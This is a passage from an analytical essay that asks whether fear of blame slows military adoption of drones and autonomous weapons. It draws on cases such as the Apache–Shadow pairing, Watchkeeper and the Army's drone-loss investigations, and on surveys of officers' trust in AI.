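The Army found it harder to work out what to use its drones for than to find people to operate them. In 2006 an aviation brigade in Iraq began pairing drones with Apache attack helicopters under a unit called Task Force ODIN. Steckler (2026), who served as an Army aviation officer, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the brigade's commander, Colonel A.T. Ball, recalled that drones and helicopters succeeded in 80% of missions when working separately and up to 95% when working together.

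If those figures are right, pairing cut the failure rate from 20% to as little as 5%. But they come from one commander's account of his own unit, with no definition of success and no evidence that the two sets of missions were equally difficult. An Apache pilot who took part was also enthusiastic and felt he was seeing "the future of warfare". Steckler attributes the success to constant experimentation. The task force kept upgrading its equipment and chose aircraft to suit the mission, using drones for jobs helicopters could not do, such as staying overhead continuously and relaying radio signals beyond the horizon.

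From 2014 the Army made a different kind of pairing permanent by putting Shadow drones into Apache units, to fill the gap left by the old scout helicopters it was retiring. The Shadows were meant to provide extra surveillance for the helicopter pilots and mark targets for them with a laser. The Shadow was already ageing, and Steckler says it soon became clear that the pairing did not make units more effective. Some units went to war without their Shadows. One company commander explained that "we had more reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft in the theatre.

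The commander who left the Shadows behind had better aircraft for the same job, so refusing them was good judgement. The decision could easily be mistaken for fear of blame, because officers who feared blame also chose not to use a drone that was available and authorised. Any count of unused machines that ignores their quality will exaggerate the effect of blame.

The Army nevertheless kept the pairing until 2025, and Steckler estimates that it took hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of hours of work. He thinks the Army kept it because Army culture "rewards persistence" and promotes people who go along with a plan and report success, and because junior commanders had no good channel for raising concerns. His own squadron was named the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its "dogged commitment" to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that the pairing would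 end, the Army was still publishing papers praising it.

Headquarters chooses a system and tells units to make it work. A commander who has about two years in the post can report progress, which looks like good leadership, or report that the system is useless, which may look like an excuse. A falsely positive report mostly harms later commanders and the budget, so the commander sends it. Headquarters takes it as evidence that the system works and pays for another year, and the next commander inherits a programme with a record of reported success.

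This can happen without anyone lying outright. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complaints must pass through five levels of command and each level passes on 80% of those it receives. About a third will reach the top (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). If each level also softens the wording a little, a serious problem can seem minor by the time it gets there.

In the model of an officer's choice set out earlier, an officer risked more blame by using the new machine because doing so departed from normal practice. Once superiors have adopted and praised a machine, refusing it becomes the departure. Fear for their careers can therefore lead officers to keep a bad system, just as it can lead them to reject a good new one. Something similar happened with Patriot. According to Hawley, after a 2006 test in which crews kept making the old errors, the Army asked to release the new software, saying in effect that all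 was well and mostly ignoring the problems with people and training.

Steckler's evidence about rewards comes mainly from his own experience in one part of the Army, and he does not compare the careers of officers who praised the Shadow with those of officers who criticised it. Institutional interest also helps to explain why the Army persisted with the Shadow for a decade, since a drone that served helicopter pilots did not threaten the helicopters' budget. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who headed the Army's aviation centre, argued against buying more drones because too many would "start taking away from manned platforms".

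### Usefulness and money as a rival explanation

Grant's two main conditions for adoption, a definite problem to solve and steady funding, offer a simpler explanation than careers or blame. Grant set out to explain why the services did not adopt the most capable drones even though they had plenty of money, mature technology and an operational need. They bought mostly simple drones such as the Predator and did without advanced combat jets such as the Air Force's X-45 and the Navy's X-47.

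Usefulness explains that pattern fairly well. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had no serious air defences, so a slow, cheap aircraft that could watch a road all day was more useful than a stealthy one. But institutional interest would also explain it, since an uncrewed combat jet competes directly with fighter pilots for missions and a Predator mostly does not.

The table applies Grant's two conditions to the cases from Iraq and Afghanistan. Only the Predator and Reaper were among the programmes he studied.

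| System | Did it solve a definite problem? | Did it have steady money? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot's automatic mode | Yes, ballistic missiles too fast for people to handle | Yes, with repeated upgrades from 1988 | The Army relied on it, then the Air Force restricted it after two shootdowns |
| SWORDS | In principle, but it was unreliable | No | Three went to Iraq and stayed in fixed positions |
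| Predator and Reaper | Yes, finding and striking insurgents | Yes, after 2001 | The fleet grew quickly although its pilots' promotion rates were low |
| Apache and Shadow pairing | Only poorly | Yes | The Army kept it for about a decade |

Grant's explanation closely fits both SWORDS and the Predator, and fear of blame is not needed to explain either. The Predator is also evidence against any strong version of the career argument, because the Air Force expanded its use most in the years when flying it seemed worst for a pilot's career.

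Patriot fits Grant's theory less well. The automatic mode remained just as useful against ballistic missiles, but the Air Force restricted it because it had shot down friendly aircraft. The theory is about which programmes a service adopts, and it explains less about how much freedom commanders give a weapon the service already owns.

The Shadow is the hardest case for his explanation, because steady funding kept it going long after the units that had it doubted its value. He also assumes that a service can tell whether a machine is useful. Headquarters learns this largely from the reports of officers who hope for promotion, and reports on the Shadow stayed favourable for years while units were going to war without it.

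## Peacetime rules that made individuals answer for failures, 2009 to 2024

After 2009, Britain rewrote its military aviation rules to make named officers personally accountable for the safety of its aircraft, including most of its drones. The United States already had property rules that could make a soldier pay for a lost drone, and in 2012 it began requiring senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. Critics blame all three sets of rules for slowing the adoption of uncrewed systems. Most of the machines were remotely piloted, so these cases mainly show how people react to the risk of losing an aircraft or hurting someone on the ground.

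### The Nimrod crash

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in the air over Helmand in southern Afghanistan. Leaking fuel touched a hot pipe and caught fire in a part of the fuselage with no automatic extinguisher, where the crew could not reach it. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people aboard died, in Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

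The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the accident. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) traced it through 30 years of decisions. Poor design had let fuel come near pipes at 400 degrees since the 1960s. The aircraft leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and people got used to the leaks. In 2004 and 2005 the Ministry of Defence had contractors write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. They produced a lot of paper and missed obvious risks.

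Haddon-Cave found it hard to tell who was responsible for what because so many committees dealt with safety. A former senior RAF officer also told his inquiry that airworthiness had once come first, but that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Work on an old aircraft's fuel system had an obvious cost, while the accident it prevented would never appear in anyone's record. Career incentives can therefore make officers accept too much risk from familiar equipment, as well as too little from new equipment.

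Haddon-Cave argued for a "just culture", which holds people accountable for what they do but still encourages them to report mistakes. He opposed a blame culture and thought it too easy to blame "the guy with the screwdriver". He wanted officers to be "risk sensible" rather than risk averse. His October 2009 report made 84 recommendations, many meant to clarify responsibility and simplify procedures, and the government accepted almost all of them. The report also criticised two RAF officers, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer.

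The main result was the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator that the ministry set up in 2010, as Al Defaiya's *Thales’ Watchkeeper Receives Type Design Assurance* (2013) notes. Its central idea was that each kind of aircraft should have a duty holder, a named person legally answerable for the safety risk of flying it. The Nimrod case strongly supports this idea. When dozens of people share responsibility for a safety case, each can assume that somebody else has checked it, but a single person who must answer for mistakes has a good reason to read it.

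### What a duty holder accepts

The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* sets out the rules for duty holders. The 2024 version covers how an officer takes on the role.

1. The head of each service is automatically its senior duty holder. He or she appoints "operating" duty holders by name, who are two-star officers (equivalent to a major general), and below them "delivery" duty holders, who are usually of colonel's rank or equivalent.
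2. The service sends the regulator evidence of the candidate's experience, and the regulator must endorse the appointment. The candidate takes a safety course before starting.
3. The candidate formally accepts the role, and from then on is personally and legally responsible for the safe operation and maintenance of particular aircraft.
4. The operating duty holder takes ownership of each aircraft type's safety case. It must show that the risk to life is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that reducing it further would take effort out of all proportion to the benefit.
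5. If the duty holders cannot show this, they should stop routine flying.

Commanders may not tell a duty holder how much risk to accept. If officials overrule a duty holder's safety objection when setting the budget, someone of at least two-star rank must put their name to the decision, and the duty holder still does not have to accept the risk. Duty holders answer to the defence secretary through a separate chain. The regulator intends this to create "beneficial tension" between safety and getting the job done.

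The duty holder accepts a personal legal duty of care towards subordinates, anyone else involved in the flying and members of the public who might be hurt. The regulation sets no penalty of its own, but a court or an inquiry could later examine how the duty holder carried out that duty. The duty concerns lives, not property, so a drone that falls into an empty sea may cost millions of pounds without harming anyone the duty holder must protect.

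Duty holders have a reason to be cautious, because they answer for deaths that flying causes but not for deaths that might follow if soldiers go to war without having practised with their drones. The model of an officer's choice has the same imbalance between errors of commission and omission. But the role also offers some protection if there is an inquiry, because a duty holder has expert advisers and can put objections on record.

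On operations, the commander can order flying outside the duty holder's limits if the mission requires it, accept the risk and justify the decision afterwards. Within 72 hours, the duty holder should normally widen the limits or the flying should stop. A commander who plans such a flight in advance can also accept the risk after consulting the duty holder. The commander who needs the flight can therefore take on the blame for it. If fear of blame slows Britain's use of drones, it should do so mainly in testing and training at home, and less in war.

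### Watchkeeper

Watchkeeper is the best-documented British test of whether the new regime slowed the adoption of drones. The Army bought this unarmed surveillance drone to find targets well beyond the front line. Crews operate it from ground control stations, and it does not select targets to attack. According to The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025), Thales developed it from the Hermes 450, an Israeli drone in service since 1998. The ministry ordered 54 Watchkeepers in 2007, and the first flew in Britain in 2010, the year the regulator began work.

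| Milestone | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First release to service | About 2011 | Early 2014 |
| Later release to service | November 2017 | Missed |
| Full operational capability, second stage | Early 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Retirement | 2042 | Scheduled for March 2027 |

AIN's *UK Watchkeeper UAS Gets Delayed Green Light* (2014) reports that Watchkeeper received its first release to service, the certificate that allows the forces to use an aircraft routinely, about three years late. It was the first uncrewed aircraft to go through the new authority's process, and some of the delay came from working out that process for later drones. The authority held it to the same standards as crewed aircraft. By then the manufacturer had built more than half of the drones and 14 of the 15 ground stations, so a shortage of machines cannot explain the wait. Army Technology's *Watchkeeper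 UAS* also attributes the drone's late entry into service to design certification.

Regulation therefore slowed Watchkeeper, but that doesn't show that personal accountability did. Even if no officer had been personally liable, Thales and the regulators would still have had to work out what evidence would prove an uncrewed aircraft safe, and the first project through any new procedure tends to be slow. There seems to be no published account of a duty holder who refused to let Watchkeeper fly because a crash might damage their career.

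The delay mattered because Watchkeeper could have served for about three years in the kind of war it suited best if certification had finished on time in 2011. While the Army waited, it paid for Hermes 450 flights by the hour and used those drones in Afghanistan. The Hermes 450 is a close relative of Watchkeeper, so its use suggests that British commanders were willing to fly such a drone in war while the new one was still going through certification at home. *Watchkeeper drones scrapped*, an article by the Salisbury branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reports that only four Watchkeepers reached Afghanistan, where they flew for about 140 hours over four weeks in 2014, as British forces were leaving.

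Certification also allowed Watchkeeper to fly outside the designated area around one site in west Wales where it had been tested. It could now travel from an airfield to the nearby Army training area on Salisbury Plain. Thales's chief executive in Britain called it the first drone of its type allowed to fly in British airspace. Other pilots and people on the ground shared the risk, and they would have had good reason to object without some independent assurance of safety.

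After 2014, Watchkeeper's own failures explain more of the delay. The drone missed a further release to service in November 2017. In a January 2018 letter to Parliament about the miss, quoted in UAS Vision's *Watchkeeper Misses Full Operating Capability Milestone*, the ministry's top civil servant said the Army could still deploy the drone under an emergency clearance if an operation required it. Janes (2019) attributed the missing certificate to a series of crashes. The ministry then seems to have declared the drone fully capable without the certificate, so the rule was not an absolute barrier even in peacetime.

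By 2018 the Army had lost five of the 54 Watchkeeper aircraft and the programme was £200 million over budget. Army Technology puts the eventual losses at eight or more, about one aircraft in seven. A duty holder would have been right to hesitate to fly Watchkeeper over people, whatever a crash might have meant for their career.

The Army also flew Watchkeeper for only 1,191 hours in the four years from 2018 to 2022, about 5% of the planned 6,000 hours a year. Poor weather in Britain had earlier pushed training and trials to Ascension Island in the South Atlantic. When the government announced the drone's retirement in November 2024, Janes reported that the Army was using only 11 of them and keeping most of the others in storage or for testing. Nobody has published how much of the shortfall in flying hours was due to weather, faults, money or safety limits.

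The defence secretary, John Healey, described Watchkeeper as a drone "which technology has overtaken", according to UK Defence Journal's *Army’s ageing Watchkeeper drone to stay in service to 2027*. Ministers had also concluded from the war in Ukraine that such drones could not survive modern air defences. *Replacing Watchkeeper*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, supports that judgement with losses elsewhere, including at least 15 American Reapers that the Houthis had shot down in Yemen since late 2023. Individual accountability did not cause this weakness, although a drone that takes 14 years to become fully operational, by RUSI's count, has more time to become obsolete. Watchkeeper had cost £1.35 billion by 2023. The ministry budgeted another £115.9 million for the period from the announcement to March 2027, according to Militarnyi's *UK Will Not Send Watchkeeper Drones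 to Ukraine; Fleet to Be Decommissioned*.

### Small British drones

The safety argument for strict rules is weaker for drones that a soldier can carry, and complaints about the rules are louder. RUSI's *Unshackling Training with Drones in the Army* argues that the aviation authority's rules are crippling the Army's ability to train and that the paperwork is probably driving officers to leave. Regular practice matters because drone skills fade quickly. heise online's *Regulations hinder drone training of British soldiers* reports that two members of Parliament who watched an exercise on Salisbury Plain blamed data protection and safety rules for depriving British soldiers of training that is normal in other armies.

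Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, defence researchers quoted by The National (2024), made a similar complaint about NATO countries in general. Because regulators treat drones as aircraft, units must have a drone recertified every time they modify it. This seriously hinders the use of small drones, whose radios or software need to change whenever the enemy finds a way to jam them, though it may be sensible for an airliner that changes little in 20 years.

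These critics object to the time and paperwork that the rules require, and they do not report that officers fear legal action. The late 2025 versions of the Military Aviation Authority's rules, *RA1601 Issue 4* and *RA1604 Issue 4*, do not require a duty holder for two categories of the lowest-risk small-drone flights. Some of the soldiers who complained may have been flying before these exemptions began or in a category that still needed a duty holder. But if soldiers in the exempt categories are still reluctant to fly, a duty holder's fear of liability can't be the reason.

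The Military Aviation Authority has continued to loosen the rules. Under its interim instruction *MAA RI 2026 09* (2026), approved contractors no longer have to list small drones in the lower-risk categories on the military aircraft register. The process for higher-risk drones stayed the same.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the only one of these rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon kept the two-stage senior review when it revised the directive in 2023. The Pentagon has apparently never published how many weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how long approval takes or how often officials refuse it.

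Even a very low count would be hard to interpret. The services might be avoiding the review, or they might have had few weapons ready for it. They might also have designed weapons so that a person still selects the target, which would exempt those weapons from review. In that case, the directive would have changed what the services built without officials rejecting anything.

Misreading the 2012 directive as a temporary ban could plausibly have caused delays, but nobody has measured this effect. Dickinson, a legal specialist, misread it that way, and a busy programme manager could have done the same. There is little public evidence that officials who develop or buy weapons made this mistake, and no known case of a project that ended because of it.

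The directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement, a phrase Steckler calls loose by design. The phrase lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a swarm of drones, but a commander cannot be sure in advance that an investigator will agree the level of judgement was appropriate. The White House's 2026 order to update the directive gave the Pentagon a chance to resolve this uncertainty.

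Steckler also points out that American forces have no rules of engagement written for autonomous systems. For example, crews may normally fire in self-defence without going through the full approval process, but it is unclear whether a machine can ever act in self-defence. This matters for blame because following the rules of engagement helped protect the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon for which no such rules exist would not have the same defence.

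### The "flying FLIPL"

The most direct evidence that fear of personal consequences keeps machines unused concerns small, remote-controlled American drones. Breaking Defense's *US Army takes on most effective counter-drone system yet*, published in October 2024, describes what happened when a soldier lost one. The Army classed every drone as "nonexpendable property", so units had to track each one individually, whatever its size or price. A loss therefore led to a property liability investigation, known as a FLIPL. The unit reported the loss and appointed an officer to investigate what had happened and whether the soldier was at fault and should pay.

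Colonel Nick Ryan, who directed the Army's work on requirements for uncrewed aircraft, said soldiers called one drone "the flying FLIPL and they never wanted to fly it". If it crashed, even in a combat zone, they had to form a line and search for it or go through a FLIPL, a financial liability investigation of property loss. Ryan later said some soldiers might put themselves in danger to recover a drone and avoid the paperwork.

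The rule penalized soldiers for practicing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small drone has a 5% chance of getting lost on each flight. A soldier who makes 20 flights has a 64% chance of losing at least one drone (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), while a soldier who never flies has no chance. The soldiers who trained most would therefore face the most investigations, and anyone counting investigations might conclude that they were the most careless.

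The investigation could also cost more than the drone. Greg Besaw, a senior Army logistics official, estimated in Breaking Defense's *Army to soldiers* that each investigation used $8,000 to $9,000 worth of a sergeant first class's time. The Army would therefore lose money investigating a cheaper drone even if it recovered the full price from the soldier.

In 2025 the Army replied that its rules were looser than soldiers believed. A senior officer could sign a memo to write off a drone if nobody could retrieve it and there was no sign of negligence or misconduct. The rank required depended on the drone's value.

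| Lost drone | Who could write it off |
|---|---|
| Under $10,000, with no sensitive parts | Lieutenant colonel or civilian equivalent |
| Under $250,000 | Colonel or civilian equivalent |
| Over $250,000, or containing controlled items | General |

Sydney Smith, the Army's director of supply policy, said commanders had had these options "for a long, long time". She blamed the misunderstanding partly on the layout of the property manual, which put the chapters on liability first and led readers to assume they had to investigate. She also blamed experience in Iraq and Afghanistan, where Shadow drones had occasionally strayed into other territory and others had exploited them. The Army became reluctant to write off any drone, which led to what she called "almost a presumption of guilt".

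The Army planned to send all units a memo with examples of when to write off a loss, and to publish a new edition of the manual that would list the options without liability first. Ryan wanted to go further and treat small drones as consumables, which he then thought was two or three years away. Smith said the Army already expected to be more relaxed in a war like Ukraine's. If a unit launched 100 drones on a combat mission and 15 came back, a short statement saying so would be enough to account for the rest.

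Her account suggests that soldiers are held back by the penalty they expect rather than the one in the manual. If an entire unit believes that every crash leads to an investigation, it can leave its drones unused even when a lieutenant colonel could settle the matter with a signature. A new rule may also have little effect until soldiers have seen somebody lose a drone without getting into trouble.

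The evidence is thin and comes mostly from Ryan, whose job was to get drones into use and who was arguing for a policy change. He didn't name the drone. Besaw and Smith accepted that soldiers were hesitant, but they were explaining a problem that Breaking Defense had already reported. None of them said how many flights soldiers had avoided or how many investigations had ended in a pay deduction.

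Soldiers would only call a drone the "flying FLIPL" if it often crashed or disappeared, and they might have avoided such a machine even if losing it had cost them nothing. Ryan's account also combines two deterrents, losing money and losing time. A soldier who was sure of being cleared might still leave the drone in its case to avoid weeks of forms and interviews.

### The Defense Innovation Board's interviews

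In 2024 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon, studied incentives across the department. It gathered the views of 68 stakeholders in 35 interviews and panels, and found no appetite for personal risk. Admiral Mike Mullen, a board member and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarised the study for the public in *Defense Department incentives need to change if the Mavericks are to survive*. He describes a culture of complacency in which people avoid accountability and leaders often fail to support innovators.

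The board's study covered far more people than Ryan's account, but it has less detail on any particular decision and was not specifically about autonomous systems. The board interviewed frustrated innovators, who know that somebody blocked their projects but may not know why. They might not be able to tell an official who rejected a weak proposal from one who rejected a good proposal to protect a career. The board also found uncompetitive pay, too many procedures and too little collaboration, any of which could slow adoption even among people who did not fear blame.

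Mullen's remedies address both brakes. He wants a career path for innovators, which would give people a reason to specialise, and "top cover", in which senior leaders would protect subordinates whose experiments fail. Top cover is more relevant to a commander who already has a new machine and is afraid to use it. However, it depends on the leader who offers it, and a promotion board years later may not know or care what that leader promised.

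### Replicator

In 2023 the Pentagon's leaders tried to speed up adoption with the Replicator Initiative, promising "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline of August 2025 the initiative had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, as much as 100 or more of the disposable drones common in Ukraine. The Switchblade was also only a modest step towards autonomy, since its operator picks the target on a video feed.

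Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that contracting and organisation were largely to blame. The deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had avoided creating a separate budget for it because she wanted to move quickly without "new bureaucracy". The money therefore came from the services, which insisted on using their existing types of contract instead of faster ones. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Two offices then managed the Switchblade purchase, one responsible for the aircraft and the other for its warhead.

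The officials had some stake in this explanation, since it puts the fault outside their team. There were also other causes. American factories could not produce cheap drones in large numbers, which Steckler thinks partly explains the low output. Replicator also came without new doctrine, so units had no guidance on how to fight with the systems they received.

Fear of blame may still have had an indirect effect. Steckler argues that the Pentagon added rules after each cost overrun or failed programme, until its staff learned to value compliance above everything else. In such an organisation, a familiar contract for a familiar weapon is easier to defend if the purchase disappoints. Nobody involved in Replicator has said this was their reason, so the contracting explanation has better support.

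### A software update in the Red Sea

In 2024 American warships in and around the Red Sea were fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking ships with missiles and drones. An anonymous Navy officer told Steckler that one captain postponed installing a software update that used artificial intelligence during the fighting. The officer said the captain was unsure about using the system in combat. The account doesn't identify the ship or describe what the software did, so readers can't tell whether the update would have made any weapon more autonomous.

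Steckler attributes the delay to a lack of doctrine and training, which left the captain with no basis for trusting the software. The captain also had a good tactical reason to wait, because the crew knew the existing software and could be attacked before they had learned how the new version behaved. Similar misunderstandings of how a system behaved had contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster and, by one account, to the second Patriot shootdown in Iraq.

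Fear of blame could also have led the captain to put off the update, since investigators would have been more likely to question an update that failed in battle than a decision to delay one. But the officer mentions only uncertainty, and a captain unconcerned about promotion might well have made the same decision.

This case shows that combat does not always speed up adoption. Unlike the officials who sent the unfinished armed Predator to war in 2001, the captain in the Red Sea already had a system the crew knew how to use, and a mistake while learning a new one could have sunk the ship.

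## What surveys and experiments show about fear of blame

The Navy captain who put off a software update in the Red Sea may have distrusted the software, feared blame if it failed, or both. One account is not enough to tell which. Researchers can learn more by asking many officers what worries them, or by changing one detail of a scenario and seeing whether officers' choices change. They have done so since at least 2015, but nearly all of their studies measure trust in a machine. An officer can trust a machine and still refuse to use it for fear that one failure would damage their career.

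### Ground controllers and officer cadets, 2015 to 2019

The political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American ground controllers, who direct air strikes close to friendly troops, and the observers who assist them. According to StrategyPage's *Morale* (2017), the survey took place in 2015 and covered the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force. Macdonald and Schneider explained in War on the Rocks that respondents chose between crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones in scenarios that varied the risk to aircrew, ground troops, civilians and the mission. When aircrew and ground troops were both at high risk, 63% preferred a crewed aircraft, even though a drone would have kept the aircrew out of danger.

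Macdonald and Schneider concluded that troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard replied in War on the Rocks that the controllers had almost certainly never been in the situation behind the 63% figure, and that those who had worked with drones treated them like any other aircraft. Another War on the Rocks article cited the heavy demand for Predators and Reapers during the battle for Raqqa in Syria, when other aircraft were available. The American defence think tank CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) acknowledged that the survey had exposed real limits of the drones of the time but said there was no reason to give up on drones.

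The survey provides little evidence about blame. With either aircraft, a human pilot fires and the controller directs the strike, so choosing the drone would hardly change what the controller is accountable for. Distrust of the drone better explains the preference for crewed aircraft. Also, none of the choices involved an autonomous weapon.

In a larger survey in early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy in a team with robots of increasing independence (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). Only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a person controlled every function, and 6% when the robot could carry out some preprogrammed functions by itself. When the robot could use force under preprogrammed rules in a set area, 51.7% were still willing or somewhat willing.

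The last scenario involved a fully autonomous lethal robot. Galliott and Wyatt write that most of the trainees would refuse to deploy with it, but combining their figures for the three services gives about 47% who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. The rest were willing or unsure.

The trainees also rated 13 possible risks. Accuracy was important to 86% of them, safety to 83% and loss of human control to 75.5%. Accountability was important to 59.4% and somewhat important to another 29.1%. Accountability therefore mattered to most of these future officers, but less than whether the machine would work.

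That ranking is some evidence that fear of blame is not the main obstacle, but the question was ambiguous. A trainee who worried about "accountability issues" might have feared being held responsible unfairly for a wrongful death, or might have worried that nobody would answer for one, which is not fear of blame. Nearly all the trainees were also under 25 and had never commanded a unit, so they had little career to lose, and fear of blame could well increase with rank.

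Galliott and Wyatt expect a platoon to leave a robot behind if the lieutenant does not trust it, regardless of doctrine. To an outside observer, this would look the same as a lieutenant leaving the robot behind to protect their career.

### Senior American officers, 2023

Surveys like the Australian one describe attitudes but do not show what causes them, as Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College argues in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. In October 2023 he ran two experiments with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Many had decades of service, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. Unlike the Australian trainees, they had careers to protect.

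Lushenko (2023) describes the first experiment in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four specified whether decisions were tactical (on the battlefield) or strategic (about the whole war) and whether humans or machines oversaw them. The fifth specified neither. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. Trust was 18.8% lower than in the fifth group when machines oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5% lower when humans did.

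Officers' support sometimes exceeded their trust, most of all for tactical decisions overseen by machines, which they supported more than any of the other three combinations. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to support this kind of warfare because Army and Navy plans depend on it. If so, career incentives could speed up purchases, much as they kept the Shadow drone in Apache units. The same officers might later hesitate to use the machines themselves.

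In the second experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), officers judged imaginary cases in which the Army used a new AI technology against a powerful enemy. Nine features of the cases varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate how much each one changed officers' trust on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

| Feature of the case | Compared with | Change in trust |
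|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths mattered more than three times as much as full autonomy. An officer who feared an investigation would react this way, but so would one who thought it wrong to kill civilians. The cases did not specify who would be held responsible for the deaths, so the results cannot distinguish between the two motives.

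Lushenko found that officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI trusted the technology more, though the link was statistically weak. He suggests that such approval "may help shield commanders from blame" after accidents, but the experiment did not test this. Support for congressional approval was an opinion the officers held, not one of the nine features. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from "strike systems without a human to hold accountable", but that officer was worried about too little accountability, not about being blamed.

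### Taking advice from a machine, 2025 and 2026

More recent studies look at how people use advice from decision-support systems. These systems recommend something and leave the choice to a person, so they are not autonomous weapons. Researchers look for two errors: automation bias, which is relying on a machine too much, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting its advice even when it is right.

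In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer towards that option. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but these cadets showed no sign of distrusting a machine they knew well.

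Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, surveyed in 2022. Both groups averaged about 22 years old, and everyone had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer.

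In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public).

The figures for rejecting correct advice probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But they report 516 trials for the cadets, close to the roughly 524 expected if they counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). If they did, many cadets who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and kept it.

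The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to how often they switched.

The West Point experiment does not measure fear of blame, because cadets could not get into trouble for a wrong answer. They earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey, however well they did.

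In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross came closer to a real military decision by building a replica of an AI targeting system and running two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was largest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

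These results are consistent with fear of blame but do not prove it. Participants were most reluctant where a mistake would lead to the most serious inquiry, but such a mistake would also do the most harm. More information gives an officer better grounds for believing the target is correct, as well as something to show an investigator. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* lists accountability for errors among the concerns behind the project, but the researchers do not appear to have varied who would answer for a mistake.

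People may also behave differently in an experiment than in a war. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) noted that the paper cites reports from Gaza of operators approving an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders had set that level, an operator who approved a target quickly was following policy and had less reason to fear blame. The same was true of the Patriot crews who trusted their computer in 2003.

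Some people may not weigh a machine's advice at all. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes realistic simulations in which researchers watched participants decide whether to use lethal force. The researchers warn against assuming that people always take the AI's data into account. An officer who fails to consider a machine's advice is not rejecting it out of distrust or to avoid blame.

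The newer studies weaken the idea that soldiers distrust machines in general. Both groups of American cadets treated human and machine advisers much alike, and better information removed the Israelis' preference for human intelligence. If officers still avoid a machine they know is reliable, fear of blame becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Whom observers blame

An officer's fear of blame is reasonable only if other people would blame the officer more for using a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers. Half were told that the pilot was an experienced human, and the other half that it was an AI able to make its own decisions.

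Participants thought the bombing equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI, but they held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot and the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The increase for the general was medium-sized and similar in all three countries. The combined responsibility of pilot and general hardly changed, so participants had shifted some of the blame from the pilot to the general.

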